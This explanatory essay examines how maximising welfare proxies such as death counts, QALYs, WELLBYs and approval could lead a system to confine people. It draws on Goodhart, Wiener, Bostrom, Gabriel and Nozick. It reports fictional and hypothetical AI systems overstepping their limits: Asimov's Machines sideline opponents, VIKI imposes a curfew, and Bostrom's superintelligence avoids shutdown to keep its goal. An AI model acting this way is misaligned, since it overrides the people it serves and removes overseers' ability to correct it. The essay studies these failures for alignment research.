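# Proxy objectives for human welfare and the extreme policies they can produce

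## What a welfare proxy is and why maximising one causes worry

A welfare proxy is a measurable quantity that people use as a stand-in for human welfare when they try to improve it. Governments use proxies to compare health programmes and road schemes, companies use them to tune software, and AI researchers use them to train systems that act with little supervision. Common choices are life-years, reported satisfaction and approval ratings. People chose these measures because each tracks welfare fairly well in ordinary life. The worry is that when a capable system maximises one of them, the highest-scoring policy may be one that almost nobody would accept.

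Suppose a city council gives a computer system one goal, to minimise deaths. The system has the city's traffic and hospital records, which show that people who stay at home rarely die on the roads or catch infections. If the council also lets the system decide who may travel and when, an order keeping everyone indoors will score very well.

The residents want a city where people live long and also work, see their friends and go where they please. This is the **true objective**, which is what the designers or the affected people want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The number of deaths is the **proxy objective**, or proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the true objective. A **policy** is a rule for what to do in each situation, and the term covers both a council's traffic regulations and the behaviour of a trained program. An **extreme policy** pushes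 something people value to the limit of what is possible, or removes an option nearly everyone now has, and the stay-at-home order does both.

**Optimisation strength** is how widely and how well a system searches the available policies for a higher score, and it causes much of the trouble in the example. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 residents a year die on the roads and 200 die of infections they caught outside the home. A system that may only adjust speed limits might bring the road deaths down to 30. If it may also order better ventilation in schools and offices, infection deaths might fall to 150. Most residents would welcome both changes, so up to this point the proxy and the true objective agree. If the proxy stays the same but the system may also decide who leaves home, it could reduce deaths much further by keeping people at home, perhaps to 2 on the roads and 20 from infection,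 and nothing in its instruction counts against doing so.

A careful version of the example would also count the deaths that confinement causes through missed treatment or interrupted food supplies, and these might make a total lockdown a poor way of saving lives. Even then, people would be free to go for a walk only if walking happened to lower the death count.

Designers still have good reasons to use proxies. No instrument measures how well a life is going, whereas deaths are officially recorded. Some benefits also appear slowly. A school reform may take thirty years to show in adult lives, and a system that learns from feedback needs it sooner. People also disagree about the true objective. A motorcyclist and a trauma surgeon may never agree on how much risk a pleasure is worth, but both can accept a count of deaths as fact, and a council can act on that count without settling their disagreement.

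### Goodhart's law

Central banks met this problem in the 1970s. To control inflation, they set targets for the quantity of money, an intermediate variable they hoped they could manage. Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces a first-person account by the British economist Charles Goodhart. He says each country naturally chose the measure of money that had, until then, shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes (incomes in current prices) and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart allows that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked as targets.

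Goodhart stated this as a law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In his wording, a statistical regularity that people have observed "will tend to collapse" once they try to use it for control. He credits the version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her wording is broader because it covers any measure, and more categorical because it drops his "tend to". Goodhart calls his law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation, with no deeper analysis.

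Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularities the law concerns are real, not flukes in the data, but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. In the years covered by the city council's records, low death counts did go with good lives, because people could come and go as they liked. The stay-at-home order removes the freedom on which that relationship depended.

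In Goodhart's account, people change their behaviour to meet a target, and authorities who want to announce a success may ignore this when they notice it. Neither happens in the city, where nobody games the death count and it stays accurate throughout the lockdown. The proxy fails there because few deaths no longer indicate lives worth having. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat the law as a name for several distinct failures, all of which arise when someone pushes a helpful metric so far that further optimisation does no good or does harm. On that description, a proxy can be a bad guide to the best available policy even if it reliably identifies modest improvements, and its success with modest improvements is no evidence of how well it identifies the best policy.

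### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made a closely related point fifteen years before Goodhart. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that a machine can produce something its makers did not put in, contrary to a belief of the time. Wiener's example was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen. He thought such machines could be both effective and dangerous.

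Wiener's examples involve ordinary instructions. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to wage war will have to learn from war games, since real wars are too few and too destructive to train on. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under the game's rules at the cost of national survival. Wiener's general rule is that people who use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started must make certain that they have given it the purpose they "really desire" and not just a "colorful imitation of it".

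The popular form of this warning usually drops the condition about interference. The danger Wiener described requires both a slightly wrong purpose and a machine whose action is too fast or too irrevocable for anyone to correct. A council that can cancel a stay-at-home order the same afternoon has a much smaller problem than one that cannot. But Wiener did not think an off switch was enough, because operators may have full power to stop a machine and still not know until too late that they should. He compared the operators of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand because his muscles work but send back no information about where his limbs are.

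### Confinement in fiction

The example of confinement had appeared in fiction before either man wrote. In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town where a man called Underhill sells an older kind of household robot. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They open an agency, offer free trials and ask the townspeople to sign over their property in exchange for service. Underhill says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, but a humanoid replies that the Prime Directive makes this impossible. When he runs a stop light in his distress, another explains that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings", that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that the town will need no police once every person is "completely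 supervised".

The restriction comes from the last clause of the directive, which tells the humanoids to guard people from harm. A humanoid that only served and obeyed would have let Underhill drive. The magazine's line under the title makes the same point, that to serve and obey was good, and to protect was to destroy. Kirkus Reviews' notice of *The Humanoids*, which collects the novelette with its sequel, describes the outcome as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new. The humanoids act without malice. Schlock Value's review of *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021) credits the story's genius to making the robots extremely helpful, where a lesser story would have made them evil.

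"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is often grouped with Williamson's, though nobody in it is confined. Asimov's robots obey three laws. The First Law forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and it overrides their duty to obey orders. Four great computers, the Machines, run the world economy. Because they work for everyone at once, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin reasons, the First Law has widened for them into "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." Economic disruption harms humanity, and losing the Machines would be the greatest disruption, so they quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence. One man loses his factory and gets another job where he can do no damage. Executives who ignore the Machines' advice achieve nothing, because the Machines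 allow for the disobedience in their next answers. People lose their say over the future. The only person who proposes an open curb on civil liberties is the World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, who wants to outlaw the opposition, and Calvin tells him that the Machines would make it fail. She also admits that her whole account is a guess.

The same story illustrates why measures end up incomplete. A regional official explains that the Machines cannot replace the cotton industry's buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, listening to it and touching it with their tongues. The buyers cannot say what they are testing for, so there is no data to give the Machine.

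The confinement is literal again in the 2004 film *I, Robot*. VIKI, the computer that controls a new generation of household robots, decides that people cannot keep themselves safe, and the robots impose a curfew and order people home. "To ensure your future, some freedoms must be surrendered," VIKI says. Freethink's *The real danger in "I, Robot" isn't AI* quotes the speech as a case of authoritarianism with a benevolent motive. The directive is again the First Law. VIKI stretches its clause about harm through inaction from protecting individuals to protecting humanity from itself. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry on *I, Robot*, the film began as a robot murder mystery unrelated to Asimov's work, and the studio later added the Three Laws and the names of his characters.

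These stories are not evidence about how real systems behave. Williamson and the film-makers chose the endings and gave their machines the power to enforce them. They also wrote unusually rigid directives. In Asimov's laws, avoiding harm always outranks obedience, so no loss of freedom can outweigh a risk of injury, and Williamson's humanoids behave as if they followed the same ranking. A real planner might use a score that trades safety off against other goods, and it might then stop well short of a curfew.

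### Three faults that look alike

These cases involve three faults with different causes, and fixing one may do nothing to fix another. People often describe all of the cases as machines with the wrong goal, which doesn't distinguish between the faults.

The simplest fault in a proxy is that it is incomplete. The council's death count gives no weight to walking in the park or visiting a sister across town. Each of these is an **omitted attribute**, something people value that the proxy leaves out. This objection is to the choice of measure, so someone who believes that only welfare matters can fully agree with it. In principle, a better measure would resolve it.

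Some people object that maximising welfare overrides people's rights, and a better measure would not resolve that objection. Suppose the council had a perfect measure, one that correctly counted the boredom of confinement and the pleasure of a walk, and the highest total still required locking up a few hundred residents who carry a disease. Many people would say that those residents have a right not to be locked up for the benefit of others, whatever the total. They object to maximisation, and usually also to **welfarism**, the view that how well off individuals are is the only thing that counts in judging an outcome. A defender of the measure can add a heavy penalty for each rights violation. This narrows the dispute but does not settle it, because large enough benefits would outweigh any finite penalty, and the objectors think rights should not be outweighed in this way.

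The remaining fault is that a system trained on a score may learn to pursue some other goal, one that matched the score during training but diverges from it later. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. If the council trained its system in a simulated city where deaths fell every time the streets emptied, the system might learn to empty the streets. It would then keep people indoors during a heatwave, even as residents of top-floor flats died for lack of cooler air and the death count rose. This outcome would be possible even if the proxy were complete and the residents' rights were formally protected.

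The score helps to tell the faults apart. If the system scores badly despite having the means and information to do better, the fault is probably in what it learned. If the score is excellent but the residents are miserable, the measure has left something out. The hardest case to recognise is when the score is excellent and the residents are better off on the whole, but some have been wronged, because no figure on the council's screen will show it.

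Underhill's town looks like a case of an incomplete measure, although the humanoids' boast that they have eliminated unhappiness on many other planets leaves room for doubt. VIKI is harder to classify. The fault could be in the First Law, if the law as written already permitted a curfew, or in the learning, if VIKI's reading of the law had drifted from what its makers trained or tested. Asimov's Machines are the closest example of the conflict over rights. Calvin supposes that they understand humanity's good better than humanity does and are steering towards it. If she is right, their measure is complete. Byerley answers "How horrible!" while accepting her reasoning for the sake of argument.

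## Measures of human welfare and what each would recommend if maximised

To judge whether a measure of welfare is complete, we need some view of what welfare is. Philosophers mostly call it well-being, meaning whatever is good for a person in itself and not just as a means to something else. Wealth does not qualify because, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains, it is valuable only as a means.

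The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* groups the standard theories into three families. Hedonists think well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons beyond enjoyment or desire. Governments and companies use measures that borrow from these theories, usually without saying so, and the measures inherit the theories' problems.

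### Pleasure and the experience machine

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave hedonism its simplest form, valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration. The score of a life is then roughly the sum of intensity times duration, with pains counted as negative, so a long enough life of faint pleasure can outscore a short, rich one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul choosing between eighty fulfilling years as a human and a life of any length as a barely sentient oyster with some faint pleasure. If a human year scores 100 and an oyster year 0.01 (invented figures), the oyster has the better life if it lives longer than 800,000 years. Some people accept this result, but many say they would refuse the oyster's life at any length. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by also ranking pleasures by quality, so that no amount of animal pleasure could match reading Shakespeare.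 His critics reply that whatever makes a pleasure "higher" must then be something other than its pleasantness.

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) contains the best-known test of the theory. A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and has whatever experiences they chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While in the tank, they believe it is all really happening. Every two years they come out briefly to choose their experiences for the next two. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside for the sake of others. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

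Nozick expects most readers to refuse to enter the machine. He argues that people want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone long in the tank is brave or kind. And the machine would limit them to a reality that other people have made. In 1989 he described a case that needs no technology, in which a person is very satisfied with life, but their friends only pretend to admire their work, their partner has secret affairs and their children detest them. Few of us would want our own children to live that way, however good it felt.

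A system told to maximise pleasure would put people in tanks like those of Nozick's experience machine, if it could build them. People in the tanks could have the experience of going for a walk without actually walking. Nozick remarks that a person on the machine would not choose anything freely, and that free choice is part of what people want to be real.

Hedonists can reply that people who care about novels and friends for their own sake get more pleasure than people who chase pleasure directly, so the belief that reality matters would be useful even if it were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* lists status quo bias among the objections, since people may refuse the machine only because they favour whatever life they already have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unsound to dismiss hedonism after a quick run-through of the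 machine, and that seems right as philosophy. But the open dispute is a reason for caution when choosing an objective for a powerful system, because a pleasure maximiser would build such machines as if the question were settled.

### Satisfied preferences and adaptation

Desire theories would not recommend the tank, because someone who wants to write a novel and only hallucinates writing it has not got what they wanted. These theories owe much of their popularity to economics. Pleasure is private and hard to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which people reveal when they choose, and used money as a common standard.

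The difficulty with measuring welfare by satisfied desires is deciding which desires count. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free, unlimited drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, a person who starts taking the drug gains one satisfied desire a day, and a system that maximised the sum would hand the drug out. Theorists respond by giving priority to people's desires about their lives as a whole, since most people would rather not become addicts.

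The case of the orphan monk is a problem for that answer. He entered a monastery as a small child and has seen nothing else. When someone offers him work outside as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay because he has no idea what either life would be like. He gets what he prefers, but he might have been much better off outside.

An **adaptive preference** is one that has adjusted to what was available. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had a life of misfortune may come to accept deprivations that luckier people would not. Confinement could have the same effect on a large scale. If a city council kept its residents indoors for twenty years, children who grew up under the order would never have been to a park and might not ask to go. In a survey, nearly all of them might say they have what they want. A system that maximises satisfied preferences could therefore change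 what people want instead of giving them what they already want, and this may be easier.

An obvious fix is to count only the preferences people would have if they knew the facts, since informed residents would presumably want the park. But full information does not guarantee sensible preferences. The American political philosopher John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her. The fix also conflicts with a strict desire theory, on which only satisfying a person's actual desires can make them better off. On that view, opening the park does nothing for a child who has no wish to see it. A theorist who insists that the park still benefits the child has in effect put it on an objective list.

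### Objective lists and the charge of paternalism

A list can include contact with reality and the freedom to go out, which rules out both the tank and the contented shut-ins. Nozick leaned this way in his later discussion, where he held that connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters.

Critics usually object that objective list theories of welfare are elitist and invite paternalism. Suppose knowledge is on the list, and a man who would rather go fishing has to attend evening classes five nights a week. He learns a lot but hates the classes. On a simple list theory he may still be better off, and a system that maximised the items on the list would keep him in the classroom.

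Defenders of the list can reply in several ways. A hybrid theory counts a good only if the person also enjoys or wants it, which frees the fisherman but, in its simplest form, brings back the problem of the children who do not want the park. Defenders can also add autonomy to the list, so that forcing him to study does harm as well as good. A maximiser would then leave him free only while the harm is larger, and how much liberty should weigh, or whether anyone should weigh it at all, is a separate moral dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so a person can hold very elitist views about the good life and still oppose any interference with how others live. This is a good defence of people who hold such views, but a system whose only instruction is to maximise the list has no second principle to restrain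 it unless someone supplies one.

### Life-years, QALYs and WELLBYs

**Life expectancy** is the average number of years a newborn would live if today's death rates at each age stayed the same. Statisticians calculate it by adding up the shares of newborns who would reach each birthday, then adding about half a year for the incomplete last year of life. The measure counts only whether a person is alive, so a year in a permanent coma counts as much as any other. An unrestricted maximiser would ban motorcycles, alcohol and mountaineering, and would let people go outside only when doing so lengthened their lives.

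The **QALY**, or quality-adjusted life-year, corrects part of this. Each period of life is multiplied by a weight for health, from 0 for dead to 1 for full health, and the results are added:

QALYs = sum of (years in a health state × weight of that state)

Ten years at a health weight of 0.7 make 7 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Health economists designed the unit to compare treatments, but according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well-being*, people frequently use it as an indicator of welfare in general. Health is plausibly only part of well-being, and QALYs count friends, interesting work and freedom only so far as they affect health. A QALY maximiser running the city would probably make exercise compulsory and fix everyone's diet.

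The **WELLBY**, or wellbeing-adjusted life-year, replaces the health weight with a survey answer. People rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and one point for one person for one year is one WELLBY:

WELLBYs = sum over people and years of the life-satisfaction score

A programme that raises the life satisfaction of a hundred people from 6 to 7 out of 10 for two years produces 200 WELLBYs. This measure covers more than the QALY, because anything that bothers respondents, including a curfew, can lower their scores. It misses harms that respondents do not notice or have got used to. A maximiser would manipulate the answers by drugging people into contentment, censoring bad news or teaching children to expect little. If the target were the average score among the living, the death of anyone below that average would raise it.

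The choice of unit can decide whether a policy is adopted, as an example with invented figures shows. A city considers confining its residents for a year, which would add 0.01 expected life-years per person, or about three and a half days. Lack of exercise and depression would lower the average health weight during that year from 0.90 to 0.88. If the city maximised life-years, it would adopt the plan. In QALYs, the extra time adds 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 per person, but the worse health during confinement subtracts 1 × 0.02 = 0.02, so a city maximising QALYs would reject the plan for its net loss of 0.011. Across a million residents, the plan would gain 10,000 life-years and lose 11,000 QALYs.

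The table adds variations that change only how the residents react. The WELLBY rows use an assumed normal satisfaction score of 7.0 and count a score of 0 as equal to being dead.

| Measure and assumption | Gain from longer life | Loss during the year | Net per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years | 0.01 | 0 | +0.01 |
| QALYs, health weight falls from 0.90 to 0.88 | 0.009 | 0.02 | −0.011 |
| QALYs, health weight stays at 0.90 | 0.009 | 0 | +0.009 |
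| WELLBYs, satisfaction falls from 7.0 to 6.5 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| WELLBYs, satisfaction falls from 7.0 to 6.95 | 0.07 | 0.05 | +0.02 |

Maximising QALYs rules out confinement only if confinement makes people ill. If they stay healthy and are merely bored and lonely, it favours confinement. WELLBYs count the boredom, but maximising them also favours confinement once people have adapted and report almost the same satisfaction as before. In the row where maximising QALYs rules out confinement, the result would reverse if the order added a little over eight days of life per person instead of three and a half, because the gain would then exceed the loss of 0.02. Economists' estimates of the effect of real lockdowns in WELLBYs also depend on their inputs in this way.

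### Income, choices and approval

**Income per head** is a country's total income divided by its population. It omits unpaid care, leisure, health and how the money is distributed. Because income is only a means to well-being, it is a less direct measure than the health measures. Unlike maximising those, maximising income would favour keeping workers at work rather than at home. A maximiser could also raise the average by removing poorer people. If three residents earn 10,000, 20,000 and 60,000, the average is 30,000, and expelling the poorest raises it to 40,000 although nobody's income has risen.

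Under **revealed preference**, analysts infer what is good for people from what they choose. If someone takes A when they could have had B, the analyst treats them as preferring A and can represent this with a utility function, a formula that gives A a higher number than B. To compare policies, economists often add up what each person would pay for them, which gives more weight to the preferences of people with more money.

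Choices are weaker evidence of what people want than they seem. A woman who stays in on a Friday night may love television, fear the streets or lack the bus fare, and many different utility functions fit the same behaviour. People also choose things that harm them, through addiction or ignorance. An analyst can learn little from choices in ordinary weeks about what people would want in an emergency, when a government is most likely to consider confinement. A maximiser that controlled the options could make going out slow and expensive and staying in cheap. Most residents would then stay in and be recorded as preferring it.

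**Approval** and **engagement** are the measures most readily available to a software company. Approval is the share of users' ratings that are positive, or their average rating. Engagement is the time users spend or the number of times they click. Neither measure includes what users later regret or how other people are affected. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) imagine a developer, Mark, whose recommendation model maximises engagement on a social network. Mark learns that the model sharply increases political polarisation but leaves it running. They classify this as a failure of social alignment, because the system does not do what is good for society, but not of direct alignment, because it does what its operator wants.

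An unrestricted system that maximised approval would tell people what they like to hear, as real products already do to a lesser degree. One that maximised engagement would have a reason to confine people, because those who cannot go out have more time to spend on a screen.

### Bostrom's happiness machines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Bostrom, 2015) contains one of the most quoted examples of a welfare goal that goes wrong in this way. An AI system is given the goal of making humans smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things that make its user smile. Once it is superintelligent, it takes control of the world and puts electrodes into people's facial muscles to produce constant grins, because this is more effective. The goal is the same at both stages, but the range of available actions has grown, as it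 did when the city council let its system decide who may leave home.

John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes attempts to patch the goal of making people smile. If the programmers forbid the system from directly interfering with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it can implant electrodes that constantly stimulate the brain's pleasure centres. Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* reproduces a more extreme case, in which a system with hedonism as its final goal fills the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. To save resources, it builds digital minds with only the faculties that pleasure requires, so welfare as the goal defines it could be plentiful without any human beings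 enjoying it.

Bostrom calls this kind of failure **perverse instantiation**, in which a system satisfies the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. The term makes better sense for methods the programmers would reject if they saw them than for every method they did not foresee. Wiener's checkers program beat its programmer with tactics he had not foreseen, and nobody would call that perverse. If every unforeseen method counted, the term would cover most of what makes such systems useful.

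To make a machine maximise happiness, a programmer would ultimately have to define it in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers, as Bostrom (2014) explains in *Superintelligence*. No programming language has "happiness" as a built-in term, and paraphrasing it in philosophical terms only replaces one undefined word with several.

Bostrom writes that a superintelligent AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would therefore use its understanding of their wishes only where that helped it achieve that goal, for example to avoid being switched off.

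Critics think this separates understanding from goals too neatly. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, argues that anyone able to specify "make ten paperclips" should also be able to specify "without disturbing the world", and that a system which misread the second instruction would probably misread the first. Danaher mentions Richard Loosemore's related criticism that the problem assumes one particular style of AI. The critics' objection is serious if the goal is built from the system's own understanding of what people mean. But if the programmers write the goal as a fixed formula, the system's later understanding does not change it, and Bostrom's point stands.

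Bostrom concedes in the talk that his smiling humans are "cartoon examples". He would have the system learn what people value and do what it predicts they would approve of, rather than give it a longer definition. But if the system can influence what people approve of, predicted approval has the same weaknesses as other approval measures. "What people value" can also mean several different things.

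### Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values

The philosopher Iason Gabriel sorts those meanings into six possible targets, counting two kinds of preferences separately. Korinek and Balwit cite his list in their account of alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals we want them to have. The city council example can show how the six differ.

A system aligned with **instructions** does what the council literally says, so if it is told to minimise deaths, it orders everyone indoors. Gabriel compares this with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got what he asked for. A system aligned with **intentions** works out what the council meant, which was presumably fewer deaths in a city that otherwise goes on as usual. This is much better but much harder, because the system must have a good understanding of the language and customs that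 people rely on to fill in what they leave unsaid. The intentions may also be bad, since a frightened or malicious council could sincerely want a lockdown that nobody needs.

A system that maximised **revealed preferences** would watch what residents do and help them do it. Choices are imperfect evidence of welfare, and Gabriel notes that people also have preferences about one another. Some want to restrict their neighbours' private lives, and some want to see others fail. **Informed preferences** exclude those based on mistakes of fact or reasoning, but cruel and self-destructive preferences can remain.

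This leads Gabriel to **interests**, or well-being, meaning the system does what is objectively best for a person. He finds much to recommend it. People disagree about well-being less than one might expect, and most accept a core that includes health, security, food, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. A system that served these interests would not help people harm themselves, and in a group it would be less likely to harm some people to satisfy others. Because autonomy is one of these interests, confinement would count as a loss even for residents who had stopped minding it.

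He still thinks interests are not enough to determine what is right. Stealing may be in my interest, but that does not entitle me to steal. Punishing an innocent scapegoat to prevent a riot could be in a society's interest and still be wrong. The scapegoat case is the objection to maximising welfare itself, and it applies equally to locking up a few hundred residents for the benefit of the rest. Knowing people's interests also does not settle how to trade one person's good against another's, or whether future people and animals count. Some things, such as the natural environment, may matter apart from anyone's interest.

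Gabriel's preferred target is therefore **values**, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society judges it. Values can combine the other targets. For example, a system might follow people's directions within limits set by rights and by concern for those who are worst off. Values also allow a society to refuse the policy with the highest total. But people can reasonably hold different values, and a designer who picked one moral theory would be imposing it on those who disagree. Gabriel therefore seeks a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs could each endorse, rather than trying to establish which theory is true. He looks for candidates in political theory, including principles that people of different faiths and philosophies already share, such as human rights.

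## The argument that a welfare maximiser would restrict movement

Gabriel's account of values lets a society refuse the policy with the highest total of welfare. A system built to maximise that total has no such choice. The claim that it would restrict people's movement rests on four premises:

1. The system ranks policies only by the total of measured welfare.
2. The measure gives freedom of movement no weight of its own.
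3. Some available restriction on movement raises the total.
4. The system finds and adopts the policy with the highest total.

The argument has a gap. Suppose that closing the roads on icy nights would prevent crashes and raise the total above its present level. Gritting the roads might raise it further, and closing gritted roads might add nothing. The best policy would then leave everyone free to drive. So the argument needs a stronger premise about restrictions, namely that some restriction would produce a higher total than every policy that leaves movement free. If that is true, and the system adopts whatever policy scores highest, it will restrict movement.

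The conclusion doesn't strictly need the other two premises, but they make it more likely. One is that the system ranks policies only by their totals, so it has no separate rule against a restriction that scores well. The other is that free movement has no weight of its own, so a restriction lowers the score only through side effects such as poorer health or lost income.

The conclusion that a welfare maximiser would restrict movement is also weaker than it sounds, because closing one dangerous road would satisfy it. A permanent stay-at-home order would follow only if total welfare kept rising as the restriction tightened.

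### What it means to rank policies by total welfare

Utilitarianism, the best-known theory of this kind, holds that the right policy is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Sen's *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* aims to criticise it without disputing that consequences are what matter. It can do this because it divides utilitarianism into three parts. **Consequentialism** is the view that we should judge acts and policies by their outcomes. **Welfarism** adds that only individual welfare counts. **Sum-ranking** adds that we should combine different people's welfare by adding it up.

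Sum-ranking is the easiest of these to attack, because a sum ignores who gets what. The economics blog Noahpinion illustrates this with a society where one greedy person gets more and more while everyone else is kept near starvation. But abandoning sum-ranking would not necessarily help people who want to go out. Suppose a city council ranked policies by the welfare of the worst-off resident, and the worst-off were those who die in road accidents at twenty. As long as confinement left nobody worse off than that, the council would have a stronger reason to empty the roads than under sum-ranking, because the inconvenience to everyone else would no longer count.

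The dispute is more about welfarism than about consequentialism. A town might be able to pay for its hospital with a new tax, or save the same money by imposing a curfew that reduces injuries. If every resident would be equally well off under either plan, a welfarist must be indifferent between them. Many people would prefer the tax because they object to the curfew itself, apart from its effect on their welfare. They can still be consequentialists, since they can count each night of curfew as a bad feature of the outcome.

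Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses an argument by the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that any standard which counts something besides welfare, as that position does, will sometimes make everyone worse off. The two hospital plans show how this could happen. If the curfew plan also gave every resident a tiny cash bonus, everyone would be slightly better off under the curfew than under the tax. But if the bonus were small enough, an opponent of curfews would still prefer the tax, even though it would be worse for every resident.

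This objection is serious if "welfare" covers everything that is good for people, but much weaker if it is only a proxy. Everyone might score slightly lower on life-years under the tax and still have a better life, so a council with an incomplete measure cannot use this argument to defend its curfew.

### Rights that a larger total cannot outweigh

Nozick, who devised the experience machine, rejected consequentialism as well. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treats rights as **side constraints**, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that these limits forbid killing an innocent person even if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing three others.

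Treating a right as a goal has different results from treating it as a side constraint. A system with the goal of minimising wrongful imprisonment would lock up one innocent resident if a gang would otherwise kidnap three, whereas a system under a side constraint against wrongfully imprisoning anyone could not.

A person may accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a worse month later, because the same person gets both the pain and the relief. Utilitarians accept the same kind of trade between different people. Nozick objects that people are separate, so one person loses while others benefit, and no larger being exists who suffers the loss and then enjoys the gain.

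The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Nozick's objection to utilitarianism is incomplete. Utilitarians can hold, without believing in a larger being, that reducing costs is rational wherever the costs fall, and that a visit to the dentist is just the case where only one person is involved. To answer them, Nozick needs the further claim that costs and benefits can be balanced only within a single life.

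Even if Nozick is right about that, his argument doesn't cover many forms of confinement. A stay-at-home order may lengthen the life of each person it confines, in which case it doesn't sacrifice anyone for anyone else. This is **paternalism**, interference with people for their own good. Nozick opposed it, but he admitted that a ban on sacrificing one person for another does not alone rule it out. In his chapter on risk, he allows some violations of rights if the victims receive full compensation, and a planner could claim that the extra years of life are enough. To rule out such an order, a right has to protect people's choices even when they choose badly. According to the encyclopedia, Nozick's work contains material for such a right, but no compelling case for it.

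It is also unclear whether side constraints are absolute. Nozick left open whether they could be violated to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely", since people's separateness can matter to some extent without making their rights absolute.

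Course notes from Pomona College describe a version of the scapegoat case in which a sheriff could save ten lives by executing one innocent man. Utilitarians can reply that the execution might have other bad consequences that outweigh saving the ten lives. But their answer depends on those consequences, whereas Nozick's does not. If his defenders allow an exception to save ten million lives, they have to say how many lives are enough to justify one, and his constraint then works like a very large weight.

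### Sen's liberal paradox

Liberty can conflict with welfarism even in a form that doesn't require adding up people's welfare. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved this using the **Pareto principle**, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. The principle doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's, and it seems hard to object to.

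Sen asked whether a rule for making social choices could satisfy this principle and also protect a minimum of liberty. For liberty, he required only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly. The rule also had to work whatever people prefer and always leave at least one best option. No rule can meet all of these conditions.

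His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, then notorious for its sex scenes, and two men known as Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy it, but as the philosopher G. A. Cohen puts it in a summary reproduced by Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), his desire to corrupt Prude is stronger than his desire to enjoy his own corruption. So their rankings are:

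- Prude: nobody reads it, then Prude reads it, then Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, then Lewd reads it, then nobody reads it.

| Options compared | What settles the choice | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it, or nobody does | Prude's liberty | Nobody reads it |
| Lewd reads it, or nobody does | Lewd's liberty | Lewd reads it |
| Prude reads it, or Lewd does | Both men's agreement | Prude reads it |

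The resulting ranking is circular, so whichever option society chooses, another is better. Nobody reading the book is better than Prude reading it, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, and Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it.

The same thing could happen with movement. Suppose a town under curfew issues one evening pass. A timid resident wants everyone to stay in, but would rather use the pass himself than let his reckless neighbour have it. The neighbour wants to go out, but would rather see the timid man forced out. Both prefer the timid man having the pass to the neighbour having it, so the Pareto principle favours sending him out, even though he wants to stay in.

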